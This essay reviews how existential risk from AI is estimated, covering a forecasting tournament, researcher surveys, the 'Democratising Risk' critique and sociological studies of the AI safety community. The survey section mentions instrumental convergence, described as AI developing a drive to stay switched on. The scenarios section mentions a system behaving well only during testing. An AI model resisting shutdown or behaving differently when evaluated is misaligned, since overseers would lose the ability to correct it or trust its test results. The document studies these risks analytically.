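Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of debate neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The researchers suspected that people defend their existing beliefs more readily when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. Some participants blamed the format. They wrote to mostly anonymous teammates in comment threads and often waited more than a week for a reply, and one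 participant had forgotten the argument by the time the reply came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the gap between the two groups' estimates could partly reflect who joined. Agreement within a selected group is weaker evidence than it looks. This applies to the superforecasters too, who had built their reputations on short-term questions for which "nothing much will change" is often a good answer.

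An even more awkward result came from a separate survey of the public, in which people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff, speaking for himself, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it would have been weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. He may be right, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would exceed the difference between the experts and the superforecasters.

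### Were the forecasters any good?

By 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had been almost equally accurate, and both much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

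Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

The experts' success in forecasting AI progress does not show that they are right about extinction. They were further off than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected renewable hydrogen to cost 3.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected 4.50, and the actual price was 7.50. The experts may expect all kinds of technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. AI's Olympiad medal gives forecasters a reason to revise a low estimate of the risk if they based it on slow progress,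 but tells them little if they based it on powerful AI being manageable.

The most important finding for the one-in-six estimate is that accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about the risks by 2100. The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge those views, but so far they can't.

### Why AI experts disagree

Surveys of AI researchers have found similar disagreement. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Researchers asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. Others, asked only about these outcomes happening because humans could not control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent.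 The narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers to find out why such estimates differ. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Their answers clustered into two outlooks. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the ideas that safety researchers use. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the theory that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones,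 such as staying switched on.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas, and Field concluded that AI safety needed to start by explaining its concepts better. This is the deficit model from the Cumbrian case, applied to people with doctorates. Unfamiliarity may partly explain their lack of worry, but the survey can't show this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that they need more training in statistics. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship, so the percentages are a poor guide to opinion in the profession. The two outlooks are more informative, because they show that people who give different probabilities may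 be imagining different kinds of machine.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts that it surveys roughly monthly. In a round in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, under a demanding definition. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts about AI progress, but they now expected this milestone slightly sooner. Replacing Ord's 50 per cent with 80, and keeping his 20 per cent for losing control, would raise his figure for AI from 10 to 16 per cent. But the panel's definition differs from his, and the judgement about losing control, on which experts differ most, would be no better supported than before.

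### Multiplying by eight billion

Some of the disagreement about probabilities makes a large difference to expected deaths, the average toll if the same gamble could be repeated many times. Expected deaths are the chance of extinction multiplied by the number of people alive today, about 8.3 billion, who are treated for simplicity as the population at risk.

The experts' 6 per cent probability of extinction from all causes implies 498 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 1 per cent implies 83 million. For extinction caused by AI alone, the figures are 249 million and about 32 million. The two groups' estimates for all causes therefore differ by 415 million expected deaths, far more than the number killed in both world wars.

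Including catastrophes that leave survivors lowers the ratio between the experts' and the superforecasters' expected death tolls. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which today would mean 830 million people. The experts gave 20 per cent to any catastrophe and 6 per cent to extinction, which leaves about 14 per cent for catastrophes with survivors, though subtracting medians is only approximate. The experts' expected toll is then at least 614 million and the superforecasters' at least 149 million, so the experts' figure is about four times as high, compared with six times for extinction alone.

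Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, so two people can quote the same risk while expecting very different numbers of deaths. Suppose a superforecaster gives extinction a 1 per cent chance and a permanent dystopia in which nobody dies early a 5 per cent chance. By Ord's definition, her existential risk is 6 per cent, the same as the experts' figure for extinction, but her expected deaths are still 83 million, a sixth of theirs. In their 2021 critique, Cremer and Kemp proposed separating the study of extinction from the ethics of humanity's potential, which would remove this confusion.

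Longtermists also count people who would never be born. If we include 100 billion future lives, a modest figure by the field's standards, the superforecaster's 1 per cent implies an expected loss of nearly 1.1 billion lives. That is more than double the experts' expected toll of 498 million, which counts only people alive now. Including future lives multiplies her expected loss by 13, whereas adopting the experts' probability would multiply it by six. Whether to include them is a disagreement about values, which a forecasting tournament could not settle.

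### The case against the numbers

Some of the criticism comes from inside the field. In 2020, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods researchers have used to quantify existential hazards, from extrapolating historical records to polling experts. They found no single best method, but found that people in the field often repeated figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. Anyone who wants good estimates therefore has reason to stop quoting an informal poll as though it were a measurement.

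Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that none of the three ways to ground a probability works for extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by induction from many similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no such reference class. Scientists can sometimes deduce a probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought too unreliable to guide policy.

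A subjective judgement can still earn trust if the person making it has a good record. Weather forecasters have one, because it rains about seven times out of ten when they say 70 per cent. But nobody can build up such a record for very rare events. If one forecaster says 1 per cent, another says 0.01 per cent, and the event doesn't happen, both look right. Telling them apart would take hundreds of comparable questions, and the tournament's check shows that easier questions help little.

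In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter asked why people want such numbers. He argued that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when they are weak and outsiders distrust them, because numbers help them make decisions without appearing to rely on their own judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers formalised its cost-benefit analysis of dams and harbours largely because rival agencies, railways and power companies were attacking its decisions. French state engineers, whose elite status protected them, could rely more on their own judgement.

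Existential-risk researchers fit part of this description. They belong to a young field with little institutional standing, and a probability lets a minister put extinction on the same chart as floods. But Porter's engineers gained trust by following public rules that left little room for personal judgement, whereas Ord offered his personal judgement and labelled it as such. When others quote the figure without that label, it has the authority of a calculation that nobody has made, and policy may rest on Ord's judgement without the consent of people who never accepted it. This objection is about legitimacy, so it would still apply if one in six were correct.

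### The case for them

Ord anticipated some of this in *The Precipice*. He pointed out that some people take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others one in 50. He thought the meaning of such phrases also shifts with the stakes, because calling an extinction risk "highly unlikely" suggests that we can ignore it. He wanted his estimates to be definite so that others could improve on them.

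A deeper defence of such estimates is the title of an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade offs*. Suppose a government is offered a 10 billion dollar programme to make AI safer. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than 10 million dollars, so by that standard the programme would need to save about 1,000 lives in expectation. Among 8.3 billion people, that means lowering the chance of extinction by one in 8.3 million. A minister who declines only because nobody can know the probability is still acting, without saying so, as if the reduction were smaller than that.

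But the test is worryingly easy to pass. Hardly anyone could prove that a programme with a plausible case for preventing extinction fails to reduce the risk by one in 8.3 million, so the calculation would approve almost any such programme. One reader of the essay said he strongly preferred estimates backed by randomised trials to ones "based on vibes that are essentially made up". The essay's author agreed that weak evidence should count for less, and objected only to those who reject quantification in principle.

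The comparison is harder, and more useful, when the alternative is a good one. Charity evaluators estimate that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly 5,000 dollars, so 10 billion dollars would save about two million people if the programmes could spend that much as effectively. To match this, the AI programme would need to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.024 percentage points. That is less than a hundredth of the AI risk the experts estimated, and about a sixteenth of the superforecasters' estimate. The comparison depends on both the probability of extinction and how much of that risk the programme would remove, which neither group estimated.

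### Ranges, scenarios and maps of options

Stirling saw an alternative to giving ministers either a made-up number or no number. He pointed to the Bank of England, whose interest-rate committee publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons. A panel on AI could do the same with its probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median estimate for AI extinction was 3 per cent, but a quarter of them put it at 0.25 per cent or below and another quarter at 12 per cent or above. Publishing the range would represent their views more honestly than the median alone, but it would not necessarily change the decision. By the American standard above, the programme is justified across that whole range if it removes even a thousandth of the risk.

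Scenarios could change which programme the government funds. Safety tests before release would help if dangerous behaviour showed up in them, but would help much less if a system behaved well only during testing, or if society gradually handed control to systems that passed. A single probability doesn't distinguish these cases. Ord had described the scenario behind his number, so in his update he could explain which part the arrival of language models had changed.

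Stirling also suggests decision rules meant to work without probabilities, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule would favour stopping AI development if extinction is among the scenarios considered, but might favour continuing if it isn't. An analyst can't include every imaginable disaster, or she would have to forbid almost everything, and she can't leave out the fanciful ones without making a rough judgement of how probable they are.

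In multicriteria mapping, Stirling's preferred method, people score several policy options against criteria they choose and weight themselves. In 1999 the food company Unilever paid for him and his colleagues to try it with leading science advisers on genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them.

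Something similar might help with AI, where people who disagree about the danger sometimes agree about what to do. In Field's survey, 43 per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Asking respondents only for probabilities would miss this common ground.

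Asking how easily a decision can be reversed might change policy most directly. A company that offers an AI model through its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. A regulator cannot choose between these options from the chance of AI causing human extinction alone, whether that is 0.38 or 10 per cent. Reversibility is a reason to keep the model on the company's servers, although Stirling's wish for several approaches at once is a reason to let many independent developers work with the weights.

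## "Democratising Risk": a 2021 critique from inside the field

In December 2021 the existential-risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised their field's foundations and numerical estimates in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They called the study of catastrophe vital but argued that the field's dominant approach represented few people's values, relied on poor methods and might even make a catastrophe more likely. A later version appeared as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

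### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp identified three beliefs in the field's best-known texts, above all Bostrom's, and called the combination the "techno-utopian approach". The first is the transhumanist hope of becoming posthuman. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, so adding more happy people makes the world better. The third is strong longtermism, the view that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the far future.

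These beliefs lead to enormous numbers. They cite an estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people, or ten million billion, could yet live even if nobody ever leaves Earth. By that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten million is worth as much as saving a billion people today. Bostrom's estimates also count digital minds running on computers in space, and are far larger.

The approach also affects what counts as a catastrophe. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom included any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. By that definition, a world where people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology has suffered an existential catastrophe, just like a world that nuclear war empties next year. Cremer and Kemp thought most people would reject this. They had little direct evidence of public opinion,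 but cited a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also conceded that an unpopular view may be correct.

This is a value disagreement, and it makes less difference to the case for preventing extinction than "Democratising Risk" implies. One reader, who recommended grants in the field, gave the example of someone who has no transhumanist hopes, expects eight billion ordinary people to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and gives each future person 1 per cent of the weight of someone alive now. The roughly ten trillion future lives would then count as 100 billion, or about twelve times the present population. Such a person would still give preventing extinction a very high priority, but would have no reason to consider a pause in technological progress a disaster.

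### Separating extinction from ethics

Cremer and Kemp wanted to divide the subject into four parts. Scientists would study what could cause a global catastrophe and what could cause human extinction. Philosophers would study whether and why extinction would be bad, and what kinds of society are worth having. People could then share the scientific work while disagreeing about the philosophy. For example, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of future people from being born. She and a total utilitarian could still use the same estimate of how likely extinction is.

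Ord had tried to stay neutral in a different way, by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined. He proposed that we reduce the risks to a safe level and then decide together what to aim for, in what he called the Long Reflection. But as Cremer and Kemp pointed out, nobody can say which risks threaten our potential without some idea of what it is. The definitions also don't specify how severe or permanent a loss has to be, so two researchers who share Ord's aims could still classify the same event differently.

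The proposal resembles Collins and Evans's division between technical and political questions, and Wynne's objection to that division applies here too. Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always involve some value judgement. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a disaster becomes a global catastrophe when it kills a tenth of humanity.

### Determinism, single threats and expected value

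Bostrom conjectured that unless technological development stops, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. If he is right, banning a dangerous technology only delays it. Many in the field therefore favour "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp asked why it should be easier to adjust the timing of many connected technologies worldwide than to ban a few. They also noticed that existential-risk researchers were often willing to stop dangerous biological experiments but not AI research. They suspected that this was because researchers wanted advanced AI, which, unlike experiments that make viruses more dangerous, is central to the techno-utopian future.

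The paper's main example of successful restraint is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and research seems to have declined after a 1976 convention banned hostile uses. But a state gives up little by renouncing a weapon of doubtful value, so the example is weaker evidence about restraining AI, which governments and companies expect to be extremely valuable. The complaint that the field ignored the option of stopping development is also out of date. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the field's organisations, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.

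Cremer and Kemp's second objection is that books on existential risk usually assess hazards one at a time. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also ask who and what is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what the response might do. Ord, for instance, considers supervolcanoes, but a much smaller eruption could have catastrophic effects if it damaged critical infrastructure and the failures spread. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet seems less dangerous than an eruption, but if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly.

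This is the clearest analytic gap Cremer and Kemp found, because people who want to prevent extinction need to know about such combinations. Ord does discuss "risk factors" that make other catastrophes more likely, but they thought his line between direct and indirect risks depended on which stories of extinction a researcher could imagine. A story about AI is easy to complete because there is little data to contradict it, whereas a great deal of data constrains stories about climate change. This may well bias the field towards AI, though the lack of data does not show that AI is the smaller danger.

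Cremer and Kemp also objected to using expected-value reasoning, the method behind figures for expected deaths, when the probabilities are mostly guesswork. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claiming to be a wizard offers someone 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for their wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Cremer and Kemp suggested ignoring dangers below some threshold of plausibility.

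A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the field debates, replied that such a threshold would also rule out voting, since one vote has less than a one in ten million chance of deciding an election in most American states. But the threshold applies to the chance that a danger is real, and nobody doubts that the election will happen. The critic was right that people sympathetic to the techno-utopian approach, including Bostrom, were the first to write about the problem.

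### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp borrowed from climate science the idea of response risk, the danger that measures against a risk will themselves do harm. They thought the techno-utopian approach was especially prone to it. In *The Precipice*, for example, Ord named AI as the largest source of existential risk, yet he recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than a moratorium. If that research helps companies build advanced AI and the safety measures fail, the advice will have contributed to the disaster.

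They also feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, and gave several precedents:

- The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. It allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them, and it underpinned much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.
- Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the United States to give one person, the president, the power to launch its weapons, and to keep far more of its military activity secret.
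- Emergency powers became normal in the last years of the Roman Republic and of Germany's Weimar Republic, before dictatorship replaced both.
- A study of natural disasters found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.

Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel, because they posed a threat on roughly the scale that existential-risk researchers discuss. The other cases show that governments exploit fear, but not that researchers who warn of extinction make governments more likely to do so.

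Cremer and Kemp connected these precedents to the field through Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". He imagined a technology so destructive and so easy to use that civilisation could survive only under worldwide surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Forum critics objected that he was exploring a hypothesis, not claiming it was true, and that he had discussed the danger of despotism at length. Cremer answered that what mattered was how people would read the paper. Bostrom had published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had told a general audience that such changes "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". Both points are fair, but when Cremer and Kemp wrote that he "argues for the need" for such surveillance, they left out his condition that such a technology exists.

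A larger weakness is that "Democratising Risk" claims the techno-utopian approach carries an especially high response risk but declines to compare it with the alternatives. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, which it argues the field should take more seriously, might require intrusive monitoring of laboratories and computer chips, and acting slowly is also risky.

### What they asked for, and what STS had already said

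Cremer and Kemp made four main requests, and STS scholars had made similar ones.

| Request | Similar STS idea | Where Cremer and Kemp found support |
|---|---|---|
| State the moral and factual assumptions behind each risk analysis | Jasanoff's question about framing; Stirling's advice to present assumptions alongside each interpretation | Their own reading of the field's definitions |
| Adopt methods from disaster research and climate science | Jasanoff's question about vulnerability | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and disaster researchers |
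| Bring in people with different knowledge and beliefs | Wynne's evidence that experts miss what others know | Models of how groups solve problems |
| Let citizens judge the field's recommendations | Wynne's and Jasanoff's case for public involvement in framing risks | The political theorist Hélène Landemore, and experiments with citizens' assemblies |

Cremer and Kemp reached these ideas almost entirely without STS. None of the 190 notes in the 2024 text cites Jasanoff, Stirling or Wynne. The text mentions STS once, citing an article by Allan Dafoe to report that STS scholars largely dismiss technological determinism. Cremer and Kemp also cite Dafoe for a more sophisticated form of determinism, in which military and economic competition drives states to adopt whatever gives them an advantage.

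The overlap gives the STS ideas some independent support. It also means Cremer and Kemp missed some warnings, including Jasanoff's concession that opening a dispute to the public can inflame it.

### The reception

Cremer described colleagues' reactions to the paper in a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She and Kemp had sent drafts to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to disagree. Many responded generously. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared it would offend the effective altruist donors who funded the field. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over it. Cremer added that they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

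Several funders replied in the thread. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was among the first. He apologised for what Cremer and Kemp had gone through and offered to fund other critics. A commenter from Open Philanthropy, one of the largest donors, wrote that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". These assurances are some evidence that the senior scholars had misjudged the donors, but they don't show how funders would treat a less prominent critic in private. Researchers who expect punishment may also keep quiet even when no funder intends any.

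Other readers disputed the content. The most common complaint was that the paper covered too much and often asserted that the field was wrong without answering the field's best arguments, such as the case for differential technological development. Cremer replied that she and Kemp had meant to list open questions and had taken a position on only a few. That is hard to reconcile with their charge that the approach is too flawed to rely on. One grantmaker, however, said the paper had persuaded them to put less weight on technological determinism.

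A later dispute concerned Émile Torres, whom the forum had banned and who said they had co-written an earlier version of the paper. Some readers thought Cremer and Kemp had been deceptive in not disclosing this. According to Cremer, Kemp and Torres had written a very early draft, and she joined them in December 2020. She and Kemp then split from Torres over content and tone, and rewrote it. The two had also worried that readers would dismiss the arguments because of Torres's name. Cremer wrote that the reviewers she had complained about knew nothing of that draft, so it can't explain their hostility. It also doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound.

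The worst fears did not come true for Kemp, whose work the Cambridge centre was still publicising a year later. That work included *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which called for legitimate and democratic assessment of extreme climate risks. Changing how effective altruists made decisions was harder. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Vox, 2023), Cremer recalled asking MacAskill in February 2022 for whistleblower incentives, conflict-of-interest rules and democratic control of some grants. She said that effective altruists ran an essay competition for criticism but adopted none of her suggestions.

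That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Cremer thought her reforms would probably have reduced the damage. *Doing EA Better*, another forum post, published anonymously in 2023, went further and blamed the movement's homogeneity for its failure to see the danger. But professional investors with no ties to effective altruism also invested in FTX and missed the fraud, so homogeneity can't be the whole explanation. Rules on disclosure and whistleblowing make more sense as a remedy because they work whether or not the people in charge think alike.

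### Does a homogeneous field reach worse answers?

Cremer and Kemp argued that a more varied field would also be more accurate. They relied heavily on a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers search a ring of 2,000 random numbers for the highest one. Each has a simple search rule, such as looking one, seven and ten places ahead, and moves there when the rule finds a higher number. When one gets stuck, the next takes over from the same place. In computer trials, ten solvers picked at random did slightly better than the ten who had performed best alone, because the best performers used similar rules and got stuck in similar places.

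The model doesn't fit existential-risk research well. Its solvers all agree that a higher number is better, whereas Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people disagree about what to aim for. The solvers can also see at once when somebody finds a better answer, which nobody can do with two rival forecasts of extinction. The accompanying theorem is weaker than it sounds, as the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014. In its proof, the group of top performers becomes copies of a single solver, so the theorem shows only that a varied group beats one good solver repeated many times.

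Studies of real groups conflict. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues found that a group's performance on a range of tasks depended only weakly on its members' intelligence, but in 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual intelligence explained most of a group's performance.

The 2022 forecasting tournament provides a rough test closer to the subject. More of its experts than its superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, so Cremer and Kemp's argument implies that the experts should have done worse, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions. However, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts, which favours combining views.

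The Cumbrian case suggests that variety helps when it adds missing expertise. The ministry's advisers needed to hear from ecologists, and adding physicists of different ages, nationalities or incomes would not have helped. Philosophers have dominated the upper levels of existential-risk research, so Cremer and Kemp's claim is most convincing where the field needs knowledge that philosophers lack, such as how epidemics spread or why power grids fail. It is less convincing as a general rule that more varied groups are right more often.

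### Who may decide

Cremer and Kemp mix a claim about accuracy with one about legitimacy when they argue that democracy would both improve judgements about risk and respect the people whose future is at stake. The legitimacy claim is that a small group of similar people has no right to decide for everyone else. Only the accuracy claim needs the evidence from forecasting and group problem-solving.

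One possible objection is that existential-risk researchers only publish and give advice, and don't make decisions. Cremer and Kemp answered that this advice already reached governments, and that Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, had cited Ord. One forum critic then asked whether their argument would also condemn the IPCC, whose scientists are mostly well-educated Western men and care more about the environment than the average voter. Cremer replied that many countries ran citizens' assemblies on climate change without replacing the IPCC. The IPCC's member governments also approve the summaries of its reports line by line. An unrepresentative panel can therefore give legitimate advice if accountable people decide what to do with it. This weakens the legitimacy argument for diverse staff but supports the one for democratic judgement.

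The same critic pointed out that majorities once held abhorrent views about women, animals and people of other races. Small groups of reformers were right to oppose those views. But those reformers mostly had to persuade others before the law changed, much as Cremer and Kemp want the field to win citizens' approval for its recommendations.

Cremer and Kemp also expected democracy to restrain dangerous responses, but their own precedents are evidence against this. Elected politicians passed the Patriot Act, by 98 votes to one in the Senate. Cremer and Kemp had in mind assemblies of ordinary citizens who hear evidence and deliberate. Such assemblies might be more careful than a frightened legislature, but none of the paper's historical examples tests that.

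Another commenter raised a longtermist objection, that the paper did not mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democracy. If people not yet born have interests, a vote among the living leaves out most of those affected. Researchers could offer to speak for future people, but those people can't authorise a representative or dismiss one who gets their wishes wrong.

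## Two field studies of the AI safety community

Cremer and Kemp criticised existential-risk research from inside the field. Two later studies looked at the AI safety community from outside, much as STS scholars would study any group of researchers, and asked where its members meet, who pays them and how they decide that a claim is good enough to act on. Shazeda Ahmed and four Princeton colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in *First Monday* in 2024. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares AI safety with two other causes that effective altruists support, tropical diseases and meat grown without animals.

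### Epistemic cultures and epistemic communities

Ahmed's title borrows the term "epistemic culture" from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who used it for the arrangements by which a field comes to know things. Her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures* compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in collaborations of hundreds and put great effort into understanding the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked at individual benches, and when an experiment failed they usually varied the procedure and tried again without finding out why. Both fields produce reliable results despite these differences, so saying that AI safety has an epistemic culture is not a criticism.

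Ahmed and colleagues also call AI safety an epistemic community. The political scientist Peter Haas defined that term in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. One of Haas's examples was the close-knit network of atmospheric scientists and officials who were right that certain gases were damaging the ozone layer and pressed governments to restrict them.

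The Princeton group defines the term more loosely, as a community with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Sensibly, this definition doesn't require recognised expertise, since critics and defenders of AI safety disagree about whether the community has it.

### Four places where the community makes its knowledge

Ahmed and colleagues traced how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came together, then examined four practices through which people develop them and pass them on. They aimed to describe the community in detail, not to measure its size or poll its members. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends her evenings reading safety papers recommended on the forums.

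Forums and career advice bring such people in and teach them what the problems are. 80,000 Hours steers readers towards careers it considers high-impact. Much of the debate about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, happens on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Readers of LessWrong vote on posts, and votes from highly rated users count for more. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, people join the Alignment Forum by winning the trust of existing members, for example with good posts on LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. (Transformer is an online publication about AI. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, so it has ties to the community it describes.)

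AI safety work gets its urgency from forecasts. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) already described forecasts of AI capabilities as a common feature of AI safety research, at a time when the field had no conference of its own. Many forecasts come from inside the community. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, compared the computing power needed to train AI with that of the human brain to estimate when AI might transform the economy. She shared her draft on the forums, not in a journal. Young researchers choose careers partly based on such estimates.

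Research papers turn the worries into problems that engineers can work on. The best-known example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), set out five, including how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things that its instructions don't mention. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect this problem to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips. But a person can work on the robot problem without finding the paperclip scenario plausible, so a shared vocabulary is weak evidence that researchers hold the same beliefs.

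Prize competitions attract newcomers and reward particular lines of work. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy, offered up to 1.5 million dollars for arguments that substantially changed its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Two months later his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed and the fund dissolved. Few academic fields offer that much money for criticism of their own views, but the fund itself would have judged whether an argument had changed its estimates.

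The Princeton study's main finding is that these practices reinforce one another. Forum readers become researchers, their papers supply material for forecasts and prizes, and the forecasts and prizes draw in more readers. Members have also spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas keep reaching governments even when outsiders criticise them.

Most of this seems right, but Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies the harms of existing systems. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how unusual the arrangement is. Economists also train one another, read the same unpublished working papers and award each other prizes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims, but this is true mainly of claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such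 as a respected insider's forecast.

Ahmed's group began a second project, on the daily work of alignment researchers, according to the announcement of a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

### Three causes and their experts

Taillandier and colleagues combined three projects that had started separately. The first involved interviews between 2013 and 2017 with 55 scientists, officials and charity workers about neglected tropical diseases. The second used 76 interviews and on-site observation between 2010 and 2023 to study cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in a bioreactor. The third involved interviews between 2016 and 2021 with 46 people in effective altruism, existential-risk research and transhumanism, around San Francisco and in Oxford, Cambridge and London. The researchers then did 40 more interviews together, 15 of them about AI safety.

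The researchers studied "metric work", their term for making the rankings, categories and estimates that effective altruists use to decide where money should go. Effective altruists usually judge a problem by how important it is, how tractable it is, and how much others neglect it. Each cause raised the awkward question of why anyone should accept answers from people with no training in the subject.

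Health organisations coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" in the early 2000s to draw attention to illnesses that received less money than HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, added those three diseases to the group, arguing that they were underfunded too. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical disease. The campaign group Giving What We Can used his work to justify its ranking of charities. One interviewee wondered how far "a smart but non-expert person" could get by reading.

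Experts outside the movement could at least catch its mistakes. In 2012 Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of how much good deworming pills do. Taillandier and colleagues write that Cochrane, a charity that reviews medical evidence, had found significant errors in the figures behind the estimate.

There was less evidence to check on cultured meat. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, thought competitive products might take 10 to 70 years. It had already given one organisation a favourable rating when it called its own calculation of that organisation's cost-effectiveness too speculative. Scientists and founders in the industry complained to the interviewers of dogmatism and missing qualifications. One of them added that effective altruists had brought in a lot of money, "which has been good".

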